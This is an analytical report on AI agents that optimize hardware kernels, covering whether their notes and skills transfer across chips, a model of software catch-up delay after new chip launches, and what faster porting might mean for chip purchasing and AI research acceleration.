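Algorithms depend least on the chip, and FlashAttention's running softmax has lasted for three generations. Smaller optimizations vary more in how much they depend on it. AccelOpt, an agent system for Amazon's Trainium accelerators, made two similar-looking algebraic changes (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *AccelOpt*). It replaced θ − γλθ with (1 − γλ)θ, so the kernel can calculate 1 − γλ once in advance, which saves work on any chip. It also replaced x ÷ (1 + e^−x) with x × sigmoid(x), which is the same function, because Trainium has a special instruction for it. On a chip without such an instruction, the second change may gain nothing.

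Some low-level tricks also work on chips from different makers. AMD reports that its agent GEAK v3 sped up a matrix multiplication on the MI300X, partly by reading a number's power of two from its exponent field instead of calculating a logarithm. FlashAttention-4 uses the same field to calculate exponentials on NVIDIA's B200. This saves more time on chips whose own unit for such functions is slower.

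Correctness tests carry over well to new chips because they compare a kernel's output with that of a PyTorch version that isn't specific to any chip. Researchers have used KernelBench problems on NVIDIA's GPUs, AMD's MI350X and Huawei's Ascend 910B. The parts that measure speed need more work. To move AccelOpt to a new platform, engineers have to supply a profiling service and a description of the hardware, and a new number format may also require new limits on rounding errors.

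### Compilers

A compiler depends on the chip, but it can save an agent from learning the chip's newest instructions. In *FlashInfer-Bench*, Xing, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write the same matrix multiplication for the B200 in CUDA and in Triton. The CUDA version took 0.5 milliseconds and the Triton version took 0.11. In CUDA, GPT-5 used an older tensor-core interface, even though the researchers had provided information about the hardware. Triton's compiler chose Blackwell's tcgen05 instruction automatically. The compiler also overlapped loading with arithmetic, which the CUDA version did not do, so the new instruction accounts for only part of the difference.

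The model could use an instruction it had not mastered because compiler engineers had already done the work. They have to do much of that work again when the instructions change. *Autocomp* (Hong, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that software makes up 40–50% of the cost of developing new hardware.

### Notes from earlier attempts

AccelOpt starts each problem with an empty memory. In each round, one agent plans changes to the fastest kernels so far, a second writes up to 144 new versions, and a third turns the most useful comparisons into notes. Each note contains a slow piece of code, a fast one, and a general lesson, such as moving a repeated calculation out of a loop. The memory holds up to 16 notes, and once it is full, new notes replace the oldest.

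On 14 kernels, AccelOpt raised the average speed from 49% to 61% of the roofline on Trainium 1 and from 45% to 59% on Trainium 2. Most of the gain came from the search itself. With memory, the system reached about the same speed in 13 rounds as it did in 16 without it, which cut the cost by 16–17%, but the best kernels were hardly any faster. When it could develop only one kernel at a time, it did slightly worse with memory (a 1.20× speedup) than without (1.23×). The researchers suggest that the notes in memory can limit the search when the candidates are too similar.

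The system never reused these notes on the other chip, or even on another kernel, but its method transferred easily. In their conference slides, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) list the same base prompt of about 1,700 tokens for both Trainium generations. The system also made 24 Triton kernels on NVIDIA's H100 1.27 times as fast on average.

Autocomp reused work from one problem on another. It chooses one optimization at a time from a menu, such as changing the tiles or overlapping two steps. After optimizing a matrix multiplication, it recorded the sequence of choices and tried the same sequence on matrices of a similar shape, followed by a short ordinary search. The table gives the average speed relative to the accelerator's standard library, for the same number of calls to the language models:

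| Calls | Starting afresh | Reusing the sequence | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.7× | 4.6× | 24% |
| 200 | 4.2× | 5.0× | 19% |

A full search takes about 1,000 calls. The advantage of reuse shrank as the budget doubled, so some of it may be speed that a longer search would find anyway. The test covered six matrix shapes on one simulated accelerator. Hong and colleagues also ran Autocomp on a second accelerator, with a different size and number format, by changing the list of instructions and a few lines of the prompts, but they did not try the old sequences there.

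Other tests of memory disagree. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) reports that an agent using the same language model solved 84.6% of its tasks with a memory of past decisions and their results, and 55.2% without it. The kernels that could be compared ran 1.43 times as fast. In *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026), an agent on the A100 reached a speedup of 1.82× with a search memory and 1.72× without, a difference that could be due to chance.

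Notes may help only a model that is good enough to use them but wouldn't find the same ideas without them. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues doubled AccelOpt's memory from 8 notes to 16, the speedup rose by 4.6% with a small Qwen model writing the code and by only 0.6% with the stronger gpt-oss-120b.

### Taking expert kernels apart

*KLineage* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) learns from kernels that experts have already written, whereas an agent's notes contain only what the agent managed to discover. It starts with a fast kernel and has a language model remove one optimization at a time, checking after each step that the kernel still works. Reversing the steps gives a path from a simple kernel to the expert's. Each step becomes a "skill" that describes the optimization, where it belongs in the code, what must be true for it to work, and what can go wrong. A skill enters the library only if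 an agent given only that skill can reproduce its effect.

The researchers built separate libraries for the H100, the Blackwell-based RTX PRO 6000 and Huawei's Ascend 910B, using five expert kernels for each. They then tested agents on five operations that had contributed no skills to the libraries. On the H100, an agent with the library wrote kernels that were 1.73 times as fast as those of an agent without it. On the Ascend chip, its kernels were 1.41 times as fast on the four operations that both agents solved, and only the agent with the library solved the fifth.

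In a broader test with 100 KernelBench problems, the library made the largest difference on the Ascend chip:

| | Without the library | With the library |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA: problems solved | 100 | 100 |
| NVIDIA: mean speed relative to PyTorch's compiler | 1.05× | 1.32× |
| Ascend: problems solved | 68 | 100 |
| Ascend: mean speed relative to ordinary PyTorch | 0.63× | 2.09× |

The speeds have different baselines, so they can't be compared directly. But the number of problems solved suggests that stored knowledge helps more when the model has less information about a chip, which is encouraging for new chips.

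Giving an agent the experts' source code worked much worse than giving it the skills. On the operations the library came from, the agent with the source code wrote slower kernels in all ten cases. Its kernels took 1.12 to 1.48 times as long for matrix multiplication and one other operation, and 37 to 105 times as long for a kind of linear attention. The agent picked up single optimizations but failed to combine them. An agent may therefore learn little from an archive of fast kernels unless someone also records why each part works.

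Zhang, Yu and colleagues don't report testing one chip's library on another. Some skills clearly wouldn't transfer, such as those for arranging data for Hopper's WGMMA instruction, which Blackwell lacks. Rebuilding a library costs only $92 to $197 for five kernels, but someone must first write good kernels for the new chip. The researchers argue that engineers usually start with core operations such as matrix multiplication, and that skills from those few kernels could help agents with the rest. If they do, the library would shorten the later part of the catch-up delay more than the beginning.

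### When old notes mislead

The most careful test of reused knowledge kept the chip and the problem the same and changed the kernel language. In *MetaKernelBench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models 74 problems on the B200 to solve in two languages, CuTe DSL (which FlashAttention-4 uses) and TIRx. Each model first worked on a problem in one language for 40 minutes and wrote notes in plain English. A fresh copy of the model then used those notes to solve the same problem in the other language, and the researchers compared its kernel with one the model had written in that language without help. They tested both directions.

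The average effect of the notes ranged from a 19% loss to a 29% gain, depending on the model and the direction. These scores combine speed and correctness, and a kernel that went from failing to working counted as four times as fast. Four of the six models gained in both directions. But the notes made the result clearly worse on at least 16% of problems for every model, and on as many as 45% for one. The comparison also doesn't count the work that went into the first attempt, so an agent that used the notes drew on twice as much work.

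Whether notes helped depended mainly on how good the first attempt was. When the first attempt had done clearly better than the model's unaided attempt in the second language, the notes improved the result in 71% of cases. When it had done clearly worse, they harmed the result in 54%. An engineer with a new chip can't make this comparison in advance, because nobody yet knows how well an unaided attempt would do.

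Harmful notes often ruled out an approach without enough evidence. In one case, GLM-5.3 wrote that a step-by-step calculation could not move into the kernel. The next copy cited this and left the calculation in slow PyTorch code, although the same model had moved it into the kernel when working without the notes. In 17% to 68% of cases where notes had harmed a result, depending on the model, the agent repeated their unverified claims in its own notes, so a mistake could persist for several rounds.

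This problem could get worse when the chip changes, because a conclusion that was correct on the old chip may be wrong on the new one. For example, a note that a tile doesn't fit in Blackwell's shared memory may not hold on Rubin, which has more. Notes can mislead even when only the task changes. In *HTAM* (2026), when an agent reused its memory on a second benchmark, its speedup on one operation fell from 0.62× to 0.52×.

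One way to limit the damage is to test each skill before storing it, as KLineage does. Notes could also list the chip and the measurement behind each claim. Kundu and colleagues also tell an agent that has stopped improving to try a different algorithm, language or data layout. That might help with a common failure in MetaKernelBench, where an agent copied the earlier design without looking for a better one.

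### Training data and better models

Finished kernels can also become training data for the next model, but at first very little code uses a new chip's instructions. Xing and colleagues blame this scarcity for GPT-5's failure to use tcgen05 in CUDA. The version they tested dates from August 2025, about a month after the first public code for FlashAttention-4, so it is very unlikely to have learned from that code. They also gave GPT-5 a list of attention optimizations and advice on the hardware instructions, but it did not write a correct kernel that used them in any of ten attempts.

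Researchers can use AI to produce some of the missing examples. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs* does this for HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. Models are worse at HIP than at CUDA and sometimes call functions that don't exist. The lab used agents to create 500 new tasks and write verified kernels for them. It trained a small open model on these kernels, then used reinforcement learning to reward kernels that were correct and fast on AMD's MI350X.

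After each stage, more of the model's kernels compiled and correctness improved. Beating PyTorch's speed remained difficult, and the lab concluded that this requires much deeper knowledge of the hardware. The model seems to have learned HIP, the language AMD's chips share, more easily than how to write fast code for one of them.

Larger projects use similar methods. *CUDA Agent* (2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning on artificial kernel tasks of increasing difficulty. According to Yu and colleagues, its kernels beat ordinary PyTorch on 99% of the simplest KernelBench problems. *daVinci-kernel* (2026) trains one model to choose skills from a library, write kernels with them and summarize its successes as new skills. If the reward is speed on one chip, though, part of what the model learns will be specific to that chip.

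Better general models may matter more than any of this. In Xing and colleagues' tests with 2025 models, AI-written Triton kernels for matrix multiplication and attention ran at less than half the speed of the best libraries on most workloads. By October 2026, GPT-6-Astra was writing Triton kernels that ran faster than expert kernels on the same chip. The tasks differed, and Triton's compiler may also have improved, but the change is large. A model that reasons better about profiles and documentation can use that ability on any chip, including one missing from its training data.

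### The proposed cycle

FlashInfer-Bench is an attempt to turn these pieces into a continuous process. Its developers record the operations that real models run, agents write kernels for them, and a benchmark checks and times the results. Software then swaps the fastest correct kernel into a serving program such as SGLang, so faster kernels go into use without anyone editing the program. The task descriptions and recorded workloads don't depend on the chip, but each stored kernel lists the GPUs it is for. On a new chip, the agents could start with the same tasks but would have to find the fastest kernels again.

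Xing and colleagues tested the mechanism for swapping kernels, but not whether one round of optimization makes the next easier. The swap itself added less than 0.8% to the response time. When they replaced one small kernel with each of two AI-written ones, both were slower than the original in the largest test, and the response time rose from 934 milliseconds to 939 with one and 1,055 with the other. This confirms that a kernel's speed affects the whole system.

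GEAK v3 already has a memory of this kind. Within a session, it records which changes worked or failed. Across sessions, it can reuse lessons about a particular code base. It can also extract lessons by comparing old code with its optimized version. On 16 HIP kernels, its average speedup was 3.02×, compared with 2.11× for mini-swe, the simpler agent on which AMD built it. On 17 Triton kernels, the figures were 2.22× and 1.25×. These results don't isolate the effect of memory, because GEAK v3 also has better planning, profiling and access to documents, and AMD didn't publish a test with only the memory switched off. GEAK v3 can detect whether it is running on a data-centre or a gaming GPU and adjust its advice, but AMD doesn't report whether lessons from one kind of GPU help on the other.

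People still contributed a lot to such systems in mid-2026. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a contest entry for the B200 with reusable skills, automatic tests and a record of past attempts. With human help, its kernels were 1.12 to 29.68 times as fast as the baseline. Fully automatic runs with the same kind of setup produced slower kernels.

### Less room near the roofline

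Reuse can't keep making kernels faster on one chip, because the roofline sets a limit. If the practical ceiling is 85% of peak, a kernel at 50% can become 1.7 times as fast, but one at 80% can speed up by only 6%. One of AccelOpt's kernels stopped improving after seven rounds, at about 82% of the roofline, even though the agents kept trying different ideas.

KLineage's results on the H100 show the same contrast between operations. Its matrix multiplication took 0.313 milliseconds, slightly longer than the 0.309 milliseconds for NVIDIA's heavily tuned cuBLAS. Its convolution, an operation common in image models, took 0.016 milliseconds, compared with 0.027 for NVIDIA's library.

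A new chip reopens the gap between current and achievable speed, and a new algorithm can too. But if agents get close to the maximum speed on every chip, reusing earlier work can hardly raise the final speed. It can still reduce the time and money needed to get there, so those are better measures of whether experience is accumulating.

### Code, knowledge and ability

Optimized code for a given chip accumulates because developers can add each faster kernel to a library. Code that isn't portable carries over to a new chip only if the maker keeps the instructions the code uses, which NVIDIA did when it moved to Rubin but not when it moved to Blackwell.

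Algorithms and correctness tests have carried over between hardware generations and even between manufacturers. Advice about specific hardware has helped with new operations on the same chip, but there is little evidence that it helps on the next chip. Some of it will be wrong for the new chip, and agents don't reliably notice the errors.

The evidence is strongest for the ability to optimize, since AI models have become much better at writing kernels within about a year. But most of that improvement probably came from general progress in AI rather than from experience with kernels. Training on past kernels helps, but nobody has measured how much of the recent progress it explains. So models can get better at optimizing from one chip to the next even if each round of kernel work contributes little to the following round.

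### The missing experiment

The main experiments changed something different between the first task and the second, but none of them changed the chip:

| System | What the agent reused | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AccelOpt | notes from earlier rounds | nothing | 16–17% lower cost |
| Autocomp | a sequence of optimizations | matrix size | 19–24% faster for the same number of calls |
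| KLineage | skills from expert kernels | operation | 1.73× as fast on the H100, 1.41× on the Ascend 910B |
| MetaKernelBench | notes from one attempt | kernel language | 19% loss to 29% gain |

A cheap first test would be to swap KLineage's two NVIDIA skill libraries, using the H100's on the RTX PRO 6000 and vice versa. At the researchers' allowance of $10 per kernel, testing five kernels on each chip would cost about $100. However, the RTX PRO 6000 lacks tcgen05 and tensor memory, so the test would reveal little about the harder move from the H100 to the B200.

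A full experiment could follow MetaKernelBench's design, with a new chip in place of the new language. Agents with the same model, tests, hardware manual and budget would tune the same operations on the new chip under three conditions:

- with no earlier work
- with only the algorithms from the old chip
- with the algorithms, kernels and hardware notes from the old chip

The researchers would record how long each agent takes to reach 50%, 70% and 80% of the roofline, and repeat each run several times because single runs vary a lot. The second condition would separate ideas that work anywhere from advice about the hardware. The researchers should also test both kinds of transition, one like Hopper to Blackwell, where the main instruction changed, and one like Blackwell to Rubin, where it stayed the same.

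At least three chips are needed to show whether the benefit of experience grows, since two can show only whether experience helps. Suppose an agent without notes from earlier work needs ten days on each chip. If it needs eight days with notes from one previous chip and also eight with notes from two, the saving is constant. If it needs only five days with notes from two, the saving grows with experience. Because some chips are harder to program than others, the researchers would need to run an agent without notes on every chip for comparison.

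Existing chips are a poor choice for this test because current models were trained on plenty of code for Hopper and Blackwell, so even the agent without notes would start with some knowledge of them. A company with early access to a new chip could run the test before any code for it becomes public. Outside researchers could use Gemmini, the open-source generator that produced Autocomp's accelerators, to design a series of chips with instructions that appear in no model's training data. Those chips would be simpler than a commercial GPU, but the researchers could decide exactly what changes from one to the next.

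## How much would AI progress gain if the delay vanished?

In a simple model, if kernel agents made every new chip run at full speed on the day it arrived, operators would get 7% to 32% more work out of each chip generation. That is worth about one to four months of growth in the world's computing power. It would raise computing power once, and growth would then continue at its old rate. Faster porting could matter more if it changed which chips companies design and buy, but there is little evidence of that so far.

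### A model of the delay

Let e(t) be a chip's MFU t months after deployment. It starts at e0 and approaches a final level E. Assume that engineers close the same fraction of the remaining gap each month:

e(t) = E − (E − e0) × exp(−t/τ)

Engineers close 63% of the gap in τ months, where τ is the time constant, and 95% in 3τ months. Each generation lasts T months, and the next starts again at e0.

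The shortfall from E at any moment is (E − e0) × exp(−t/τ). Adding it up over the generation gives (E − e0) × τ × (1 − exp(−T/τ)), and dividing by T gives the average shortfall. The average efficiency is therefore

average = E − (E − e0) × (τ/T) × (1 − exp(−T/τ))

Without the delay, the average would be E, so removing the delay multiplies output by E divided by the average with the delay. This factor depends on the lengths τ and T only through their ratio.

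This example uses e0 = 0.34 and E = 0.55, roughly the start and end of the H100's 16-bit training series in 2024. If τ is 12 months and T is 24 months, the average is 0.55 − 0.21 × 0.5 × 0.865 = 0.459, and the ratio of E to that average is 0.55 ÷ 0.459 = 1.20.

| τ (months) | T (months) | Average efficiency | Gain from removing the delay | Equivalent growth in computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
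| 4 | 24 | 51.5% | 7% | 0.9 months |
| 4 | 12 | 48.3% | 14% | 1.7 months |
| 12 | 24 | 45.9% | 20% | 2.4 months |
| 12 | 12 | 41.7% | 32% | 3.6 months |

The last column uses Epoch AI's estimate that the computing power of chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, this growth alone produces a 20% gain in 12 × ln 1.20 ÷ ln 2.5 = 2.4 months.

Now suppose each generation has g times the peak speed of the one before. Average output also rises g-fold, because efficiency is the same in both generations. Changing τ therefore doesn't change long-run growth. The B200's 16-bit peak, for example, is 2.3 times the H100's. If the delay in the third row vanished between two such chips, output would rise 2.7-fold in that generation. An observer might mistake this for a new trend, but output would rise 2.3-fold again in the next generation.

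### How much the assumptions matter

The two H100 measurements fit a τ of a little under four months if time is counted from January 2024. But operators had already been deploying H100s for eight to twelve months by then. If efficiency had stayed at 34% for the first ten months and then followed the curve with τ = 4 months, the average over two years would be 43%, and removing the delay would gain 28%. The earliest software was probably worse than 34%, so the H100's real loss may have been larger.

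However, the model weights every month equally, while most customers receive their chips well after launch. Suppose operators install a generation's chips at a steady rate over T months. Few chips are then in use when the software is at its worst, and the 28% falls to 16%. The table shows how this change affects the four standard cases, and what happens if software improves by more than it did in H100 training. The last column assumes a total rise of 2.77×, the GB300's gain on DeepSeek-R1 in the server test.

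| τ and T (months) | Standard case | Steady installation | Speed rises 2.77× in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 24 | 7% | 2% | 12% |
| 4 and 12 | 14% | 7% | 25% |
| 12 and 24 | 20% | 13% | 38% |
| 12 and 12 | 32% | 25% | 68% |

A gain of 68% equals almost seven months of growth. That figure is based on slow catch-up, yearly hardware replacement, and one of the largest published gains, so it is closer to an upper bound than to a typical case.

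The conversion into months also overstates the gain to AI progress as a whole, because models improve through better algorithms as well as more computing power. If algorithms tripled the usefulness of each unit of computing power every year, the combined growth would be 7.5-fold a year, and a 20% gain would be worth 1.1 months instead of 2.4.

Agents might also raise E, the level at which tuning stops. Going from 55% to 80% would add 45%, or about five months of growth, which is more than any of the standard cases gain from removing the delay. But utilization can't exceed 100%. The worst case in the first table averages 41.7%, so even perfect software from the first day would multiply output by only 2.4. At current rates the world adds that much computing power in less than a year. (An algorithm that gets the same result with less arithmetic can go beyond this limit, as can a narrower number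 format.)

The model also assumes that every chip is equally hard to program, which may be wrong. Blackwell needed new instructions, tensor memory and a rebuilt pipeline, and its racks caused further problems. If τ rose from 4 months to 12 while T stayed at 24, average efficiency would fall by 11%, from 51.5% to 45.9%. Agents that kept τ at 4 would prevent this loss, but utilization would look flat across chip generations, and readers might conclude that automation had achieved nothing. Measuring the benefit would require an estimate of how long engineers without agents would have taken on the same chip.

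### Freer chip design

Faster porting could raise the rate of progress if it let chipmakers improve their chips more with each generation. If the freedom to drop old instructions made chips an extra 10% better each generation, the gains would compound to 21% after two generations, slightly more than the 20% gain from removing a delay. After five generations they would reach 61%, and they would keep growing.

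A chip maker that replaces its matrix instruction forces its customers to rewrite their kernels, so it has to weigh a better design against the time they would lose. If agents can rewrite the kernels in days, the maker might break compatibility more often. Agents could also write kernels for simulated chips, so that designers can compare two designs with good software on both before choosing one to manufacture.

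Meta already has some of this freedom, since it designs the MTIA and writes much of the software that runs on it. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) says the MTIA 450 added hardware to speed up softmax and attention, along with Meta's custom number formats. Developers still use PyTorch and Triton, while Meta's compiler engineers handle the hardware changes. Meta lists kernel-generating agents as one of many tools in its software, but doesn't credit them with the new hardware or formats.

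Another limit, unrelated to kernels, is that chips often reach production two years after designers predict what models will need. Models can change a lot in that time, so Meta releases chips more often.

### Shorter generations

The industry typically launches a chip every one to two years, but Meta (2026) says it can release one every six months or less. Its published schedule is a little slower. The MTIA 300 was in production by March 2026, and Meta planned to deploy the MTIA 450 in early 2027 and the MTIA 500 later that year. By September 2026, the planned dates were the first half of 2027 for the 450 and the end of 2027 for the 500, according to 杨 (*Meta自研AI芯片明年上半年部署，旨在降低成本，减少对英伟达依赖*). The three steps from the 300 to the 500 would therefore take at least 21 months, or at least seven months each on average.

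Such a pace makes the delay more expensive. With τ = 4 and T = 6, the model's loss is as large as a 25% gain from removing it, and with τ = 12 it is 43%. To get back to the 7% of the first table, Meta would need a τ of one month. (The model probably exaggerates Meta's problem, because chips built from the same parts don't send the software all the way back to e0.)

The delay also reduces the benefit of releasing chips more often. Suppose the chips that makers can build become 1.5 times as fast each year, about the yearly pace between the H100 and the B200. If makers release a chip every two years, buyers use designs that are a year old on average. If they release one every year, the average age falls to six months, and buyers' chips are about 20% faster. But with a τ of 12 months, the software also has less time to catch up, so output rises by only 9%. Fast tuning would restore the full 20%.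 Even that would be a one-time gain, because the underlying technology would still improve 1.5-fold a year. Growth would speed up only if each yearly release brought as large an improvement as each two-yearly release did.

Meta credits modular design, rather than agents, for its schedule. It builds its chips from chiplets, which are small pieces of silicon, so its engineers can improve part of a chip in months without redesigning the rest. The MTIA 400, 450 and 500 also fit into the same racks and network.

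The MTIA 450 also suggests that getting a model to run may account for little of the wait. Meta received the first 12 samples from TSMC, the manufacturer, on September 1, 2026. Their performance was within 2–3% of the simulations, and one of Meta's own models ran on the first day. Yet Yee Jiun Song, Meta's vice president of engineering, expected months of debugging and optimization while TSMC was still increasing production. Song doesn't say how much of that time is kernel work. Because tuning happens while production increases, finishing the kernels sooner might make the chip faster when it reaches the data centre without making it arrive earlier.

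### Anthropic's AMD purchase

If porting becomes easy, companies can buy whichever chip does the most work per dollar. A chip that does the same work for 20% less lets a buyer get 25% more computing power from the same budget. Such differences seem to matter a lot to Meta. Song called a price difference of about 30% "completely unacceptable" at Meta's scale, and the company cancelled Olympus, a planned chip for both training and inference, partly because of cost.

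Software has been a large part of AMD's disadvantage. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) cites an independent test in which AMD's MI300X reached about 620 of its advertised 1,307 TFLOPS, or 47%. It was slower than the H100 despite its higher peak. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) also found the MI300X generally slower than the H100 and H200 in its training tests and linked the gap to immature software. At 75% of peak, the chip would deliver 980 TFLOPS, 58% more than the 620 measured in the independent test.

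Anthropic's purchase of AMD chips in July 2026 looks like an example of agents opening up the market, since good agents make unfamiliar hardware less risky for a buyer. The company had used Claude to bring up the MI355X, in three days by its own account, before it agreed to deploy up to two gigawatts of AMD's MI450 series, starting in the first half of 2027.

But Anthropic's Tom Brown gave more ordinary reasons in AMD's announcement: securing capacity and matching workloads to different kinds of hardware. AMD also committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which makes the deal more attractive however much work porting takes. The MI455X that Anthropic is buying has a different instruction set, so the earlier bring-up at most made Anthropic more confident that it could repeat the work.

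In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD GPUs, three times as much as Anthropic, beginning with the same MI450 series (OpenAI, 2025). At that time, about half a year before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, AI-written kernels were still far behind expert ones in most tests. OpenAI was therefore willing to take on AMD's software before agents were good at this work. Like Anthropic, it had a financial incentive, though a different one. AMD gave it warrants for up to about 10% of AMD's stock (Tom's Hardware, *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*). Agents may have made Anthropic's decision easier, but the chip shortage and AMD's generous terms could explain it without them.

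### Meta trains on AMD's chips

*Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers from Meta and AMD moved the training of recommendation models, which predict what users will click on, to AMD's MI350X. Meta now trains these models on tens of thousands of the chips. On ten production models, with the same number of GPUs and the same batch sizes, the MI350X averaged 101% of the B200's throughput, ranging from 82% to 130% depending on the model.

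That is a good result for a chip that was new to Meta's training fleet, though it depends partly on how Meta runs its GPUs. Meta cools them with air, so it limits the B200 to 750 watts instead of the usual 1,000, but lets the MI350X use 1,000. The B200 still does more work per watt. Meta prefers the MI350X where its total cost is lower.

AMD's tools translate most CUDA code into HIP with little manual effort. When the translated code fails to compile, Meta's agents read the errors and fix the code until it compiles, and they write replacements for missing libraries. Other agents make the translated kernels faster. They profile a kernel, match its bottleneck to a skill in a library of optimization skills written from experts' knowledge, and test the new version on inputs from real workloads.

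One attention kernel, for example, took twice as long on the MI350X as on the B200 in the backward pass. Many threads were adding to the same numbers in memory, which is slow on the MI350X because its eight chiplets must coordinate. The agent rewrote the kernel so that each group of threads adds up its results locally and writes them once. The time fell from 32 milliseconds to 14, making the MI350X 15–20% faster than the B200 on this kernel. Training of the whole model sped up by 25%. Across dozens of production kernels, the agents succeeded more than 80% of the time and cut development time by about a factor of ten.

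Zhang, Rahman and colleagues also report using the same idea on Meta's MTIA, where it made kernels of this type about ten times as fast. So at least one piece of hardware advice has carried over from one hardware maker to another. But they don't compare agents with and without the skill, so the result doesn't show how much time the earlier experience saved.

Kernels were only part of the work. On one model that ranks posts, all the changes combined raised throughput to 1.5× that of a direct port. Changes to the training set-up alone gave 1.26×, mostly because the MI350X's larger memory allowed bigger batches and less recalculation. That leaves 1.19× for kernels, including hand-tuned ones. Engineers also had to bring AMD's communication library from half the speed of NVIDIA's to within 10–15% of it, and find chips that silently produced wrong results. Matrix multiplications still took 1.3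 to 1.7 times as long as on the B200.

The paper calls the fall in switching costs fundamental, but doesn't estimate what the whole move would have cost without agents. Meta had other reasons to move, including lower costs, a more secure supply and less dependence on NVIDIA, and it had been running inference on AMD's chips since 2024. Cheaper porting probably helped Meta use AMD's chips for more kinds of work, but it can't explain why Meta first turned to AMD.

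Closer ties between chip buyers and makers could eventually affect chip design too. In a separate agreement for up to six gigawatts of GPUs, AMD is supplying a custom version of the MI450 for Meta's workloads. Customization is easier to justify if writing software for a chip with only one customer takes little work.

### When a level gain could compound

The research organization Forethought has made a general argument for compounding, based on a software feedback loop that needs no additional chips. Better AI does more AI research, which produces better software. That software makes AI more capable or cheaper to run, so more of it can work on the next round.

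Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles software efficiency r times, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the rate of AI research. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. With r = 2, the factor is 0.71, so progress accelerates. With r = 1, all doublings take equally long, and with r = 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last.

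Faster kernels let a company run more agents and experiments on the same chips, and some of those agents can write kernels, which creates a feedback loop. The agreement between AMD and Anthropic sets up such a loop, since the companies will use Claude to improve the AMD software that Claude runs on. AMD also plans to adopt Claude across its engineering and product development.

Kernel work can't keep the loop going by itself, though. Raising utilization from 55% to 85% is a 1.55-fold improvement, less than one doubling, and much of the tuning on a new chip only restores the utilization reached on the previous one. Forethought's argument must therefore rest mostly on other software progress, such as better training methods and model designs, which have no such clear limit.

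If the wider loop did accelerate, even a one-off gain from kernels would become more valuable. A gain that puts a company one month ahead leaves it about one month ahead later on. When capability doubles once a year, a one-month lead means 6% more capability. If the rest of the loop cut the doubling time to three months, the same lead would mean 26% more.

Other bottlenecks would limit the gain. Agents need chips to test their kernels, and a finished kernel doesn't speed up the factory that makes the next chip. Writing more code also doesn't speed up research in proportion. In a July note, the AI evaluation group METR (2026) considered what an eightfold rise in code output means for a researcher at Anthropic. If coding had taken up half of the researcher's time, one standard economic formula gives 8^0.5 = 2.83 times as much research. If kernel work had taken up 5% of the time, the same formula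 would give 8^0.05 = 1.11, a useful gain of 11%.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times.

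METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding supports the case for compounding more directly than anything in the literature on kernels. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached the 80% estimate.

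Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes that share. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and the extra computing power then causes part of the speedup. Counting it separately brings AI's share below 50%. One version of the argument uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

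Removing the catch-up delay for kernels would act like 7% to 32% more research compute, which by the formula would speed up software progress by roughly 3% to 13%. If agents also raised the output of all research staff by 11%, as in the example with 5% of their time, the total speedup would be roughly 9% to 20%. METR's central estimate is an increase of 90%. Kernels would account for a minor part of that even if the delay had vanished completely at Anthropic, which is a generous assumption.

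METR measured how fast Anthropic's models improve, and did not separate the effect of kernels from AI's other contributions to research. A company whose kernels had stopped improving could show the same acceleration if its agents were designing better experiments or producing better training data. The finding is more informative about the agents that write kernels. A kernel has a correct answer and a measurable speed, and METR found models improving twice as fast on this kind of well-specified work. If that pace holds, the agents that tune the next chip should be considerably better than those that worked on the MI355X, even if their kernels add little to the pace of research.
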